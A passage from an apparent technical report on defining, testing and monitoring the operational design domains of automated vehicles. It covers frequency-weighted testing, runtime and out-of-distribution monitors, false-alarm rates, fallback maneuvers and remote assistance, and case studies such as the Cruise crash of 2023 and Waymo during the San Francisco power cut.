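He explains the need for this with an image classifier that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, and one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86 percent. Both results are correct for their mix of animals. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and with that mix the accuracy is 90.7 percent. Accuracy in a domain therefore has no definite value until someone specifies how often each condition occurs.

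For a road or railway the specification is much harder, since the probability of fog depends on the season, the hour and the temperature, and a complete table of such dependencies would be too large to maintain. Wiesbrock instead asks the modeler for the overall frequency of each condition, which a weather service can often supply, and a rough description of how conditions are linked, such as "no snow when it is warm" or a curve showing temperature rising toward midday. An algorithm then searches for a joint distribution that reproduces the overall frequencies exactly and follows the links as closely as those frequencies allow. The modeler can also add noise to loosen a link. The result is a network of conditional probabilities from which a program can draw test scenes in realistic proportions.

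The modeler must also decide how finely to divide the domain. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep splitting a category until the system's failure rate is likely to be the same for every scene within it. He admits that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources. The rule is still useful because it justifies separating wet cones from dry ones but not red cars from blue ones.

Wiesbrock's worked example is a railway with tracks, signals, weather, a station, a forest and two road crossings. The cars approach the crossings without slowing down because the example leaves out dependencies between the vehicles. The report has no new test results, and Wiesbrock names a trial on an actual AI system as the next step.

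The experiments behind the proposal come from an earlier paper, *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024). The researchers first tested an object detector on images chosen to cover combinations of two, three or four attributes. The stricter the coverage rule, the less the images resembled the detector's training data, and none of the sets reproduced the developer's quality figures. They then tested a network that classifies pictures of pedestrians, whose developer reported an accuracy of about 0.955. Test sets that gave every combination equal weight produced results clearly different from that figure. Sets that matched the overall frequency of each attribute came much closer, even when the researchers had estimated the frequencies from public statistics and their own experience. Modeling the links between attributes improved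 the match further.

These results are encouraging but narrow, because the researchers drew the test images from the dataset used to train the network. The experiment shows that a good probability model can recover the developer's own figure, but not whether that figure would hold on streets the developer never photographed.

A probability model also provides a stopping rule, since the required number of tests follows from the failure rate to be shown and the tolerable risk of a wrong verdict. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that confirming a failure rate of 5 percent, give or take half a percentage point, takes 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures, if a one-in-five risk of error is accepted. Stricter targets require far more tests. Under the formula in Wiesbrock's report, it takes about 16 million tests to show that a system misses at most one person in a million, if its true rate is half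 that and the error risks are 5 and 20 percent.

Weighting by frequency can hide failures in rare conditions. If the robotaxi fails in 1 percent of closed-lane scenes, and these are 0.02 percent of all scenes, the failures add only two in a million to its overall rate. Wiesbrock discusses the same problem with a detector that misses light-skinned people on the tracks once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people 200 times as often, yet meets its target on average. He proposes setting a separate target for each group and drawing tests from within that group. A developer can do the same for closed lanes, and can test them far more often than they occur as long as the overall failure rate weights them by their actual frequency.

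A company that tests rare conditions heavily needs to know how much its test suite differs from real driving. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure this as the largest difference, for any set of conditions, between its share of the tests and its share of real driving. Because nobody knows the real shares exactly, their method gives a range. In their example, five attributes with two values each make 32 categories, and 1,600 synthetic scenarios deliberately overrepresent bad weather, night and heavy traffic. The reported difference is 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, which the researchers interpret as a very close match.

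That figure is questionable. Applying the researchers' weightings to the traffic they assume gives a difference of about 11 percentage points. The published range is much smaller, apparently because the 1,600 observations used to represent real driving are the test scenarios themselves, while the assumed traffic counts for only 5 to 20 observations. The researchers say that test suites and estimates of real conditions often come from the same limited data, and they plan to address this in later work. Any company that measures its tests against its own driving logs has the same problem.

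### Deciding to release

Someone eventually has to decide that the evidence of safety is enough. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, has published more than most companies about how it makes this decision. Its paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) sets the goal as the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase that ISO's vehicle standards also use. The paper sorts hazards into those that come from the vehicle's architecture, from its driving behavior and from running the service. Letting a passenger out beside fast traffic is a hazard of the last kind, even if the taxi drives perfectly.

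The same group's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) gives guidelines for approving individual software releases. Each candidate goes through a readiness review, which assesses the risk that would remain if the company deployed it. Treating every release as a new decision is a sensible way to handle miles driven on older software, because reviewers must consider how the changes affect that earlier evidence.

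Some of the criteria compare the system with human drivers. In its collision-avoidance tests, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start, such as a car turning across the taxi's path, and compares the system with a model of a sober human driver who always watches the road. This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. Waymo chose the standard itself, as UL 4600 permits, and another company could choose a lower one. Companies also limit the consequences of a wrong decision by launching in stages, adding streets and hours as the evidence grows.

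### Who checks the argument

An obvious objection is that the company writing the safety case wants to sell the rides, and it also chooses the domain, the tests, the indicators and the threshold. A writer who sets out to show that a system is safe may also stop looking for reasons why it isn't.

UL 4600's assessment rules only partly address this. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that the standard requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company. The assessor mainly audits the safety case for completeness and traceability, while the substantive technical assessment draws on expertise within the development team. The company need not show the safety case to anyone outside it, and the assessment report gives the degree of conformity but not the contents of the safety case.

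As defenders of the arrangement point out, nobody outside the company understands the software well enough to write the argument without relying on the developers for nearly every fact. The standard does at least stop developers from choosing the questions alone. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the 31 experts who approved the first edition came from Uber, Intel and other developers, but also from the Center for Auto Safety, an insurer and the US Department of Transportation. An explicit claim is also easier to refute than a general assurance. If a company writes that snow stops will happen twice a year, its own records can prove it wrong.

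This last reply is convincing only if someone with no stake in the answer sees both the claim and the records. An internal auditor sees both but may hesitate to stop a launch the company depends on. A regulator with crash reports but no safety case can tell that a taxi hit a barrier, but not whether the company had claimed it wouldn't.

Probability models might allow a more independent check, because a tester can use one without access to the software's code or training data. A city buying a transport service could estimate how often each condition on its list occurs, such as fog, road works or school crossings, and require the developer to pass tests sampled from the resulting model. The developer would still know far more about the vehicle, but the city would have chosen the conditions and the acceptable failure rate.

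## Noticing the edge while driving

The safety case covers the robotaxi only inside its domain, so software has to check the limits throughout each ride. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines this runtime monitoring as evaluating the written specification against the conditions that the sensors measure at that moment and place. If the specification is true for those conditions, the vehicle is inside its domain.

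The robotaxi fills in the seven rows of its table about every second and compares each value with its limit. This check is only as reliable as the measurements, and it covers only the conditions in the table. A well-monitored vehicle therefore runs checks at three layers: its position on a map, the conditions around it, and the inputs to its learned models.

### Position on the map

Position is the easiest condition to monitor. Mercedes-Benz (2021) first offered Drive Pilot, its Level 3 feature for dense motorway traffic, on 13,191 kilometers of German motorway at up to 60 km/h. The California DMV, which issues the state's permits for automated vehicles, restricted the feature to highways, daylight and speeds up to 40 mph. A car can check limits like these with a map, a clock and a speedometer.

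A map check also needs an accurate position. If an approved service road runs eight meters from an excluded freeway ramp, a satellite fix that may be ten meters off cannot show which one the taxi is on. The cautious rule is to count the taxi as inside the domain only if every position within the margin of error is inside, and to treat a large margin as a breach in itself. Mercedes-Benz narrows the error to a few centimeters by combining a special positioning system with a very detailed map.

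The map can be out of date, though. Drive Pilot receives reports of accidents and roadworks over a data link, but a lane closure from ten minutes ago will be missing unless somebody has reported it.

### Measured conditions

The robotaxi's rain row relied on a gauge up to a kilometer away, but a car can also measure the weather where it is. Drive Pilot has a wetness sensor in the wheel well. Waymo (2022) classifies the weather partly from the raindrops on its sensors' windows. The company also combined its sensor data with readings from dedicated visibility instruments to derive a live figure for visibility, which no sensor on the robotaxi measured directly.

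Rain and dirt can also degrade the sensors, so their health is another condition to monitor. A dead sensor is simple to handle if a missing reading counts as a breach, but a sensor or program that returns wrong values is harder. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. At 30 degrees Fahrenheit the road may be icy, but the module would treat 30 as warm. Comparing the value with a second source, such as a weather station, would reveal the error.

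### Warning, leaving and returning

With a single limit, a reading close to it makes the vehicle's status flicker between inside and outside. The robotaxi's rain gauge counts in steps of 0.2 mm, so its five-minute average jumps from 2.4 to 4.8 mm/h, across the limit of 2.5. In steady rain of 3.6 mm/h, the gauge records a step every 3 minutes 20 seconds. Any five-minute window therefore contains one or two steps, and the average switches between 2.4 and 4.8 every 100 seconds. By this measure, the taxi leaves its domain and returns 18 times an hour, although the rain never changes.

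A finer gauge does not prevent this switching when the rain is close to the limit. If the true rate is exactly 2.5 mm/h and each minute's reading has an independent random error, successive readings fall on opposite sides of the limit half the time, or about 30 times an hour.

A better rule has separate thresholds for warning, leaving and returning:

1. Every second, compare each reading with its thresholds. Count a missing reading as outside.
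2. If the rain average reaches 2.0 mm/h, issue a warning. The taxi takes no new rides, and its software picks out places to stop along the route.
3. If the average reaches 2.5 mm/h, the taxi is outside its domain and starts its fallback.
4. The taxi counts as inside again only after the average has stayed below 1.5 mm/h for ten minutes.

In the steady 3.6 mm/h rain, the taxi now leaves its domain once and stays out, because the reading never drops below 2.4. The warning comes with the gauge's first step, 3 minutes 20 seconds before the limit. In a 12 mm/h downpour, the steps are a minute apart, so the taxi gets only a minute's notice. The warning threshold should therefore depend on how fast a condition can worsen and how long the vehicle needs to respond. If fog can cut visibility by a meter per second and the taxi needs 60 seconds to reach a safe place, the warning for a 200 m limit should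 come at 260 m.

In drizzle of 1 mm/h, well within the domain, the gauge registers a step every 12 minutes, so the average stays at zero for only seven minutes at a time. That is too short to meet the return threshold, and a taxi that has left its domain cannot return until the drizzle eases.

Forecasts can give earlier warning that a vehicle is nearing the edge of its domain. In *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021), the system compares a forecast with two thresholds and warns "Reaching ODD limits" at the lower one and "About to leave ODD limits" at the higher. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* trains the monitor itself to predict, from a sequence of observations, whether the system is about to leave its domain.

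### Vision-language models as domain sensors

Many attributes in a domain, such as faded stop lines, have no dedicated sensor, and training a separate detector for each would take enormous effort. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which are general-purpose AI models that accept both images and text, could recognize these attributes without being trained for the task.

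The researchers collected 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 concepts. The concepts covered signs, road markings, scenery, weather and "trigger conditions" such as a hard-to-read sign. Each image had one correct label, and the researchers measured recall, the share of images for which the model named that label.

The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o depended heavily on its instructions. It scored 0.40 when it received the whole list of concepts at once, and 0.73 when the researchers split the task among five "experts", one per category, and gave each a step-by-step reasoning procedure. Asking the model to recheck its answers lowered the score to 0.36. Making it classify the street first lowered the score to 0.22, because a mistake about the street carried over into later answers.

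The researchers then gave the best instructions to four models. They also tested the models on Mapillary Vistas, an existing set of street photographs, where each model had to locate the objects it named. Precision is the share of reported objects that were really there.

| Model | Recall, 232 concepts | Recall, weather only | Precision, Mapillary | Recall, Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
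| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

The Mapillary scores are higher largely because the dataset's categories, such as roads and buildings, are few, common and easy to tell apart. On the finer concepts, Llama 4 Maverick was less reliable with rare markings and small areas of damage. Molmo-72B struggled with lane counts, damage and bad weather, and recognized only 26 percent of the trigger conditions. The weather scores come from 120 images, so the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini is about four images.

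A recall of 0.73 means missing more than one condition in four, which Ünal and colleagues judge not good enough for an onboard monitor. They recommend uses such as checking a route in advance, when a person can catch the mistakes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. Most of the images show daytime scenes, which is a more lasting weakness because a domain monitor matters most on a wet night.

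### Inputs unlike the training data

A street can meet every limit in the table and still produce images unlike the training data, as the newly coned lane did. Monitoring a learned model's inputs is meant to catch these cases.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, flight-tested a monitor for operating limits on a drone standing in for an air taxi. A learned detector searched the camera images for people on the landing site. The drone's limits were an altitude of 100 m, a speed of 15 m/s and a camera angle of 45 degrees. The detector's limits were narrower, at 20 to 50 m, 10 m/s and 10 degrees, partly because people look smaller from higher up and speed blurs the image. The monitor also measured each image's brightness, saturation, disorder and number of edges, and compared them with fixed limits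 and with the range in the training images.

Checks like these reject dark or blurred pictures, but a well-lit pedestrian in a dinosaur costume would probably pass all of them. Researchers have therefore developed scores that use what the model has learned. Hodge and colleagues review dozens of methods, most of which calculate a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

The simplest score is the model's confidence. A classifier gives each label a raw score z, then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to one. The share for label i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all labels, and the largest share is the confidence. If an ordinary pedestrian gets raw scores of 10 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "car", the confidence is 99.95 percent. If someone in a costume gets 4, −4 and −5, each raw score is six lower but the gaps between them are the same,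 so the confidence is again 99.95 percent and no alarm sounds.

The energy score keeps the information that this conversion discards. It is minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(z_j), which is about −10 for the ordinary pedestrian and −4 for the costume. Unfamiliar inputs tend to have higher energy, so a threshold of −7 would flag the costume. These figures are invented, and a real costume might get high raw scores, in which case this test would miss it too.

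Distance scores use the network's internal features, a list of numbers it computes from each image. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image's list is from the average training list, relative to how much the training lists vary. A feature three units from its average is ordinary if it usually varies by five units, but very unusual if it usually varies by half a unit. Nearest-neighbor methods measure the distance to the closest training examples, which avoids assumptions about the shape of the data.

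Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that has learned to compress the training images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar scenes poorly, so the difference between the original and the copy serves as a score for how unfamiliar the scene is. Hodge and colleagues report that these methods are less accurate for inputs at the boundary of the training data.

Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of five scores in which none was best across all datasets and models, although plain confidence did best overall. The hardest inputs for every method are those that look like the training data but mean something different, such as a stop sign printed on the back of a bus.

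### Monitoring the domain and monitoring the model

A model can get an unusual input right and a familiar one wrong. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector that fails to learn a particular sign because of how its developers tuned the training.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) warn in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor's excellent scores at spotting unusual inputs can give a false impression of safety. They therefore propose judging a monitor by how many of the model's wrong predictions it discards.

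Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared the monitoring approaches on a model that locates the runway in images from an aircraft's landing approach. They trained the model on 6,410 synthetic images within the declared limits on the aircraft's position and angle, and tested it on 2,212 images of other runways, some of them outside those limits. The model made an error on 20.2 percent of the test images.

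The researchers added three monitors. The domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and angle with the declared limits. The input monitor measures the four image properties that Torens and colleagues used and compares them with their range in the training images. The model monitor compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections during training.

| Monitors in use | Errors that still got through (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) |
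|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 |
| Domain | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Input | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The three monitors together caught about half the errors but rejected 41 percent of all images. Errors made up 20.2 percent of the images. The monitors caught 9.7 percentage points of that, while rejecting 41 percent of the images at random would have caught 8.2. About 22 percent of the images that the domain monitor or the input monitor rejected were errors, barely above the overall rate. For the model monitor, the figure was 38 percent.

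This comparison is a little unfair to the domain monitor, which is meant to keep the model out of conditions it wasn't designed for, whether or not it would have handled them. The input monitor also did far better on images the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Under the strongest blur, the model failed on 62 percent of images. The model monitor caught about a fifth of those failures, and the input monitor caught them all, but only by rejecting every image. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

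Some newer driving models produce both a planned path and a short text describing the intended maneuver. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes monitors that test whether the two agree. If the text describes a stop but the path continues through the junction, the model has failed, even on a familiar street in dry weather.

Measured conditions can also help judge how far to trust a model. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) applies this idea to the object detector of a self-parking car. The method traces a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, back to conditions such as fog, low light and speed. It links the hazard and these conditions in a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities that experts fill in and later data can correct. The network also includes the detector's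 own uncertainty, estimated by running the detector repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs vary. During a drive, measurements of rain, light and speed update the probability that the detector is reliable.

The method is still a proof of concept, and Hodge and colleagues consider this way of estimating uncertainty inadequate for most safety-critical road use. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also let software refine the domain's limits from simulated drives, and one resulting rule needs human review. If its fog figure is visibility in meters, as in their table of limits, the rule allows faster driving in rain when visibility is below about 2,600 m and forbids it when visibility is better.

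### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one second of driving in 100,000 is outside the domain, and that a detector catches 99 percent of such seconds but raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the others. In 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours of driving, it produces on average 0.99 true alarms and 99,999 × 0.001, or about 100, false ones. About 1 percent of its alarms, 0.99 / (0.99 + 100), are therefore correct, and the taxi has a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

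When the event to be detected is rare, a detector with 99 percent sensitivity may be right in far fewer than 99 percent of its alarms. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), which is about detecting rare damage in structures, calls confusing these two rates the base rate fallacy and compares it to misreading a positive test for a rare disease.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is also optimistic. Researchers commonly report the rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of unusual inputs, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) does. At a rate of 5 percent, which would look respectable in a results table, the detector would raise about 5,300 false alarms for every true one.

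A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real exits. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) calibrates the alarm on earlier runs so that the probability of a miss stays within a chosen bound, and pairs the alarm with a fallback plan. The bound is tightest when new drives resemble the earlier runs. It limits only misses, so there may still be many false alarms.

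### Reducing the cost of false alarms

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for the alarm to persist. If the taxi responds only after three alarm seconds in a row, and false alarms in successive seconds are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion. But they are probably not independent, because a shiny tanker that confuses the camera now will probably still be there a second later. If each false alarm has an even chance of being followed by another in the next second, the rate falls only to one in 4,000. Waiting also delays the response by two seconds, during which a taxi moving at 50 km/h travels 28 meters.

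Hodge and colleagues describe a less strict form of persistence, which scores overlapping stretches of time and combines the scores statistically. Several mildly unusual stretches can together trigger an alarm that none would trigger alone.

A second signal can help more. Suppose it catches 90 percent of true exits and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, ten times the first detector's. If the taxi responds only when both agree, 28 hours of driving produce 0.89 true alarms and one false one, so nearly half the alarms are right. But requiring agreement lowers the chance of catching each exit from 99 to 89 percent. The calculation assumes that the two signals fail independently, which is unlikely if both rely on the same camera facing a low sun, and more likely if one comes from a camera and the other from a wheel-well sensor.

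The taxi can also respond to a single alarm by first slowing down a little and leaving more room ahead. If each of the 100 false alarms delays the taxi by ten seconds, they add about 17 minutes to 28 hours of driving, or 1 percent. A hundred emergency stops would make the service unusable, and Ünal and colleagues point out that a needless fallback in dense traffic is itself a hazard. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that reduce a vehicle's functions as it approaches a limit, before normal driving becomes unsafe. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* suggests defining a subset of the domain for each reduced mode, so a taxi that has slowed to 30 km/h would have its own set of limits.

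Slowing down also leaves time for more readings to confirm the alarm or clear it before the taxi has to stop. When fog thickens over several minutes, responding gradually has almost no drawback. At a flooded underpass just around a corner, the taxi may have only one or two readings to act on.

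## Leaving the domain safely

When an automated taxi comes upon a flooded underpass just around a corner, it can respond only in ways its designers have prepared. If someone is behind the wheel, the software can alert them to take over. Otherwise, the taxi can continue in a degraded mode, such as driving at 30 km/h, pull over, stop where it is, or send a request for advice to a remote worker. Most of these responses end with a stopped car if nothing else works. Designers assume that a stationary vehicle is safer than a moving one that can no longer cope. This is often true, but not on a freeway, when a pedestrian is under the car, or when hundreds of cars stop at once.

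### Handing over to a person

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the Level 3 handover in detail. It covers lane-keeping systems that do all the driving on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

The handover starts with a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a request to take over. Some demands come from events the car can foresee, such as reaching the exit where the driver will leave the motorway. Others come from events that are likely at some point but unpredictable on a given trip, including road construction, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling off a truck. As soon as the demand begins, the car must shut off anything the driver was watching on its built-in screens. It keeps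 driving until the driver takes control. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a minimal risk maneuver to bring itself to a stop. It may stop on the hard shoulder, in the slowest lane or in its own lane.

Suppose the driver has ten seconds to respond, after which the car brakes at 4 m/s², which is firm but not an emergency stop. At 60 km/h the car covers 167 m in the ten seconds and 35 m while braking, or about 200 m in all. At 130 km/h, slightly more than twice the speed, it covers 361 m and then 163 m, or 524 m, which is 2.6 times as far.

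If the sensors first detect the end of the lane markings from 200 m away, a car at 60 km/h reaches that point in 12 seconds, after the driver's ten seconds to take over have run out. A car at 130 km/h gets there in 5.5 seconds, so it has to drive without markings for another 4.5 seconds or start slowing down when it issues the demand. With 200 m of warning, the driver gets the full ten seconds only at speeds up to 72 km/h. The regulation therefore requires the system to limit its speed to what its sensors and the current conditions allow. Giving the driver longer would help someone absorbed in a film, but the car would also drive further beyond its limits.

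### When nobody is behind the wheel

A Level 4 vehicle has to reach a stable stop by itself. It typically slows down first, keeps driving if it still can, looks for a place to pull over, and stops in its lane if it finds none. How far it gets depends on which equipment still works, so designers have to choose the fallback before the hardware. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* points out that, after a fault, continuing in a degraded mode can require different equipment from coming to a safe stop. A taxi that loses the sensors on its right side can still stop in its lane using the forward view, but to pull over to the right, it needs to see the bicycle lane it would cross.

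Stopping in lane is the easiest fallback to build, and SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition allows it. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as such a condition. He writes that a vehicle that waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane, in a way that a human driver would not, is arguably a Level 3 system rather than a Level 4 one. On his reading, the remote staff act as the person who stands ready to take over, so the safety argument depends partly on their availability.

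### Remote assistance and remote driving

In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work, and their replies describe a fairly consistent division of labor. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its specialists give information or advice and cannot steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck carries out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote that its cars' requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the suggestion, and it resolves most of its questions before an agent replies. Tesla wrote that its operators may also drive the car directly as a last resort, starting from a near standstill and never exceeding 10 mph.

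An adviser can therefore judge, for example, whether a lane is really closed, but cannot prevent a collision half a second away. The companies also wrote that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) reported that a federal crash investigation involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim.

In remote driving, unlike remote assistance, a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes over a video link. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that the choice between the two should depend on the operational design domain, and that developers too often pick whichever is easier to integrate. Their example is a driverless truck that travels between depots, mostly on highways.

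In a long construction zone, Hans and Walter favor a remote driver, who can take the truck through several miles of confusing markings, while an adviser can only help it past one obstacle at a time. On a remote highway with patchy coverage they favor the adviser, because a stationary truck can wait out a dropped connection. Neither a remote driver nor an adviser can usually respond in time to sudden conflicts with other vehicles, so the truck has to handle them alone. A remote driver may interpret snow-covered signals better than the software, and an adviser is better suited to rerouting trucks before a storm arrives.

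The comparison is an argument rather than an experiment, and Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving. It also assumes that a vehicle must stop before an adviser can help, but Waymo's cars can send a question while moving. The network requirement is convincing, though. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds to its overseas staff. If a remote-driving link had the same delay, sending the picture and returning the brake command would take half a second. A truck at 100 km/h travels 14 m in that time, not counting the remote driver's reaction time.

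### Stopping in a freeway lane

If a taxi stops in a freeway lane where traffic moves at 105 km/h, a driver behind it who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs about 105 m to stop. If a truck hides the taxi and swerves around it late, that driver may first see the taxi from 60 m away and would hit it at about 90 km/h. In a lane carrying 1,500 vehicles an hour, 250 drivers approach the spot in ten minutes. A remote adviser who answers within seconds reduces that number greatly, but only if the taxi can still move.

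Waymo has prepared for part of this problem. Its letter to Markey describes a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with its wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Moving ten meters at that speed takes about 11 seconds. As of February 2026, staff had used the tool only in training, so it was unproven in live traffic. A company that runs its cars on freeways needs a fallback that can get them to the shoulder after the faults it considers credible, with the creeping maneuver in reserve.

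### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, according to a law firm's report that Cruise commissioned and filed with California regulators (Cruise, 2024).

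Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software classified the impact as a side collision rather than a frontal one, so the taxi moved toward the curb at up to 7.7 mph instead of making an emergency stop in place. The pedestrian was no longer in view of the lidar's object detection. Carsifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* adds that a side camera showed her lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. The taxi was already in the curb lane and did not need to pull over, but an error in its estimated position kept the software from recognizing this. Exponent found no fault with the sensors or the maintenance, and concluded that an attentive human driver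 would have known that some impact had occurred.

The maneuver would have been sensible after a glancing blow from another car, when moving to the curb protects everyone. But with a person under the car, any movement can be deadly. The software had to choose between moving and staying still immediately after the crash, when the person was out of its main sensor's view. A remote agent could hardly have corrected the choice, because the car covered the 20 feet in only a few seconds.

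Krisher (2023) reported that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay stationary in similar cases. That remedy fits this crash but would be dangerous as a general rule on freeways. A better rule would let the car move after a collision only if the evidence shows that nobody is underneath. The same question arises with Waymo's cars, which, according to the company's letter, will pull over after detecting a collision with or without an agent's confirmation.

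The pullover also became the center of the regulatory dispute. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In briefings that day, staff played or tried to play the full video for officials but did not point out the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24.

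### The San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's software treats dark signals as four-way stops, and the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But in some cases the software first sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer.

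Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the outage to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees the state's robotaxi passenger services. Traffic signals began failing around noon without causing the cars notable trouble. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had also lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars sat at dark intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm.

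Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The figure counts stops, about two per car, although some later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. It also includes some stops with ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. Waymo told KQED that its staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars.

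*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, against six on the previous Saturday. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, others blocked fire crews, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. The agency warns that its staff recorded only some of the incidents, and that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending rides stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to return to base or find a place to park, often through more dark signals.

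Most of these cars had not left their written domain, because Waymo had designed them to cross dark intersections. They did not have enough remote staff to support them, a condition that the robotaxi's table of limits earlier in this report does not include either. Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, though, because the software sent more confirmation requests than the staff could handle.

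### Sizing for a whole fleet

The robotaxi service imagined earlier lost ten rides a day to heavy rain. A small recovery team could handle those exits if they were spread across the day, but rain, like a power cut, affects many cars at once. This is also why operators sometimes pause entire fleets for storms.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. At that ratio, 800 cars in one city would have about 19 agents. Suppose there are 20 and each request takes half a minute, so that together they can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car needs help once an hour on an ordinary day, about 13 requests arrive each minute, and chance alone would almost never bring 40.

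Now the power fails, and each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. The 800 cars initially send 80 requests a minute, twice what the agents can handle. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off once only 400 cars are still moving and sending 40 requests a minute. The other 400 are stationary, and each waits ten minutes per request. About 250 cars are waiting after ten minutes and 380 after half an hour.

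In general, if N cars drive for D minutes between requests and c agents spend s minutes on each request, the wait in an overloaded system is N × s / c − D minutes. The table applies this formula to some variations, all with 800 cars. Where the agents can keep up, the wait is only the half minute or so it takes to answer.

| Situation (illustrative) | Agents | Minutes per request | Minutes driven between requests | Wait in minutes | Cars stopped at any moment |
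|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 20 | 0.5 | 60 | about 0.5 | 7 |
| Power cut | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 400 |
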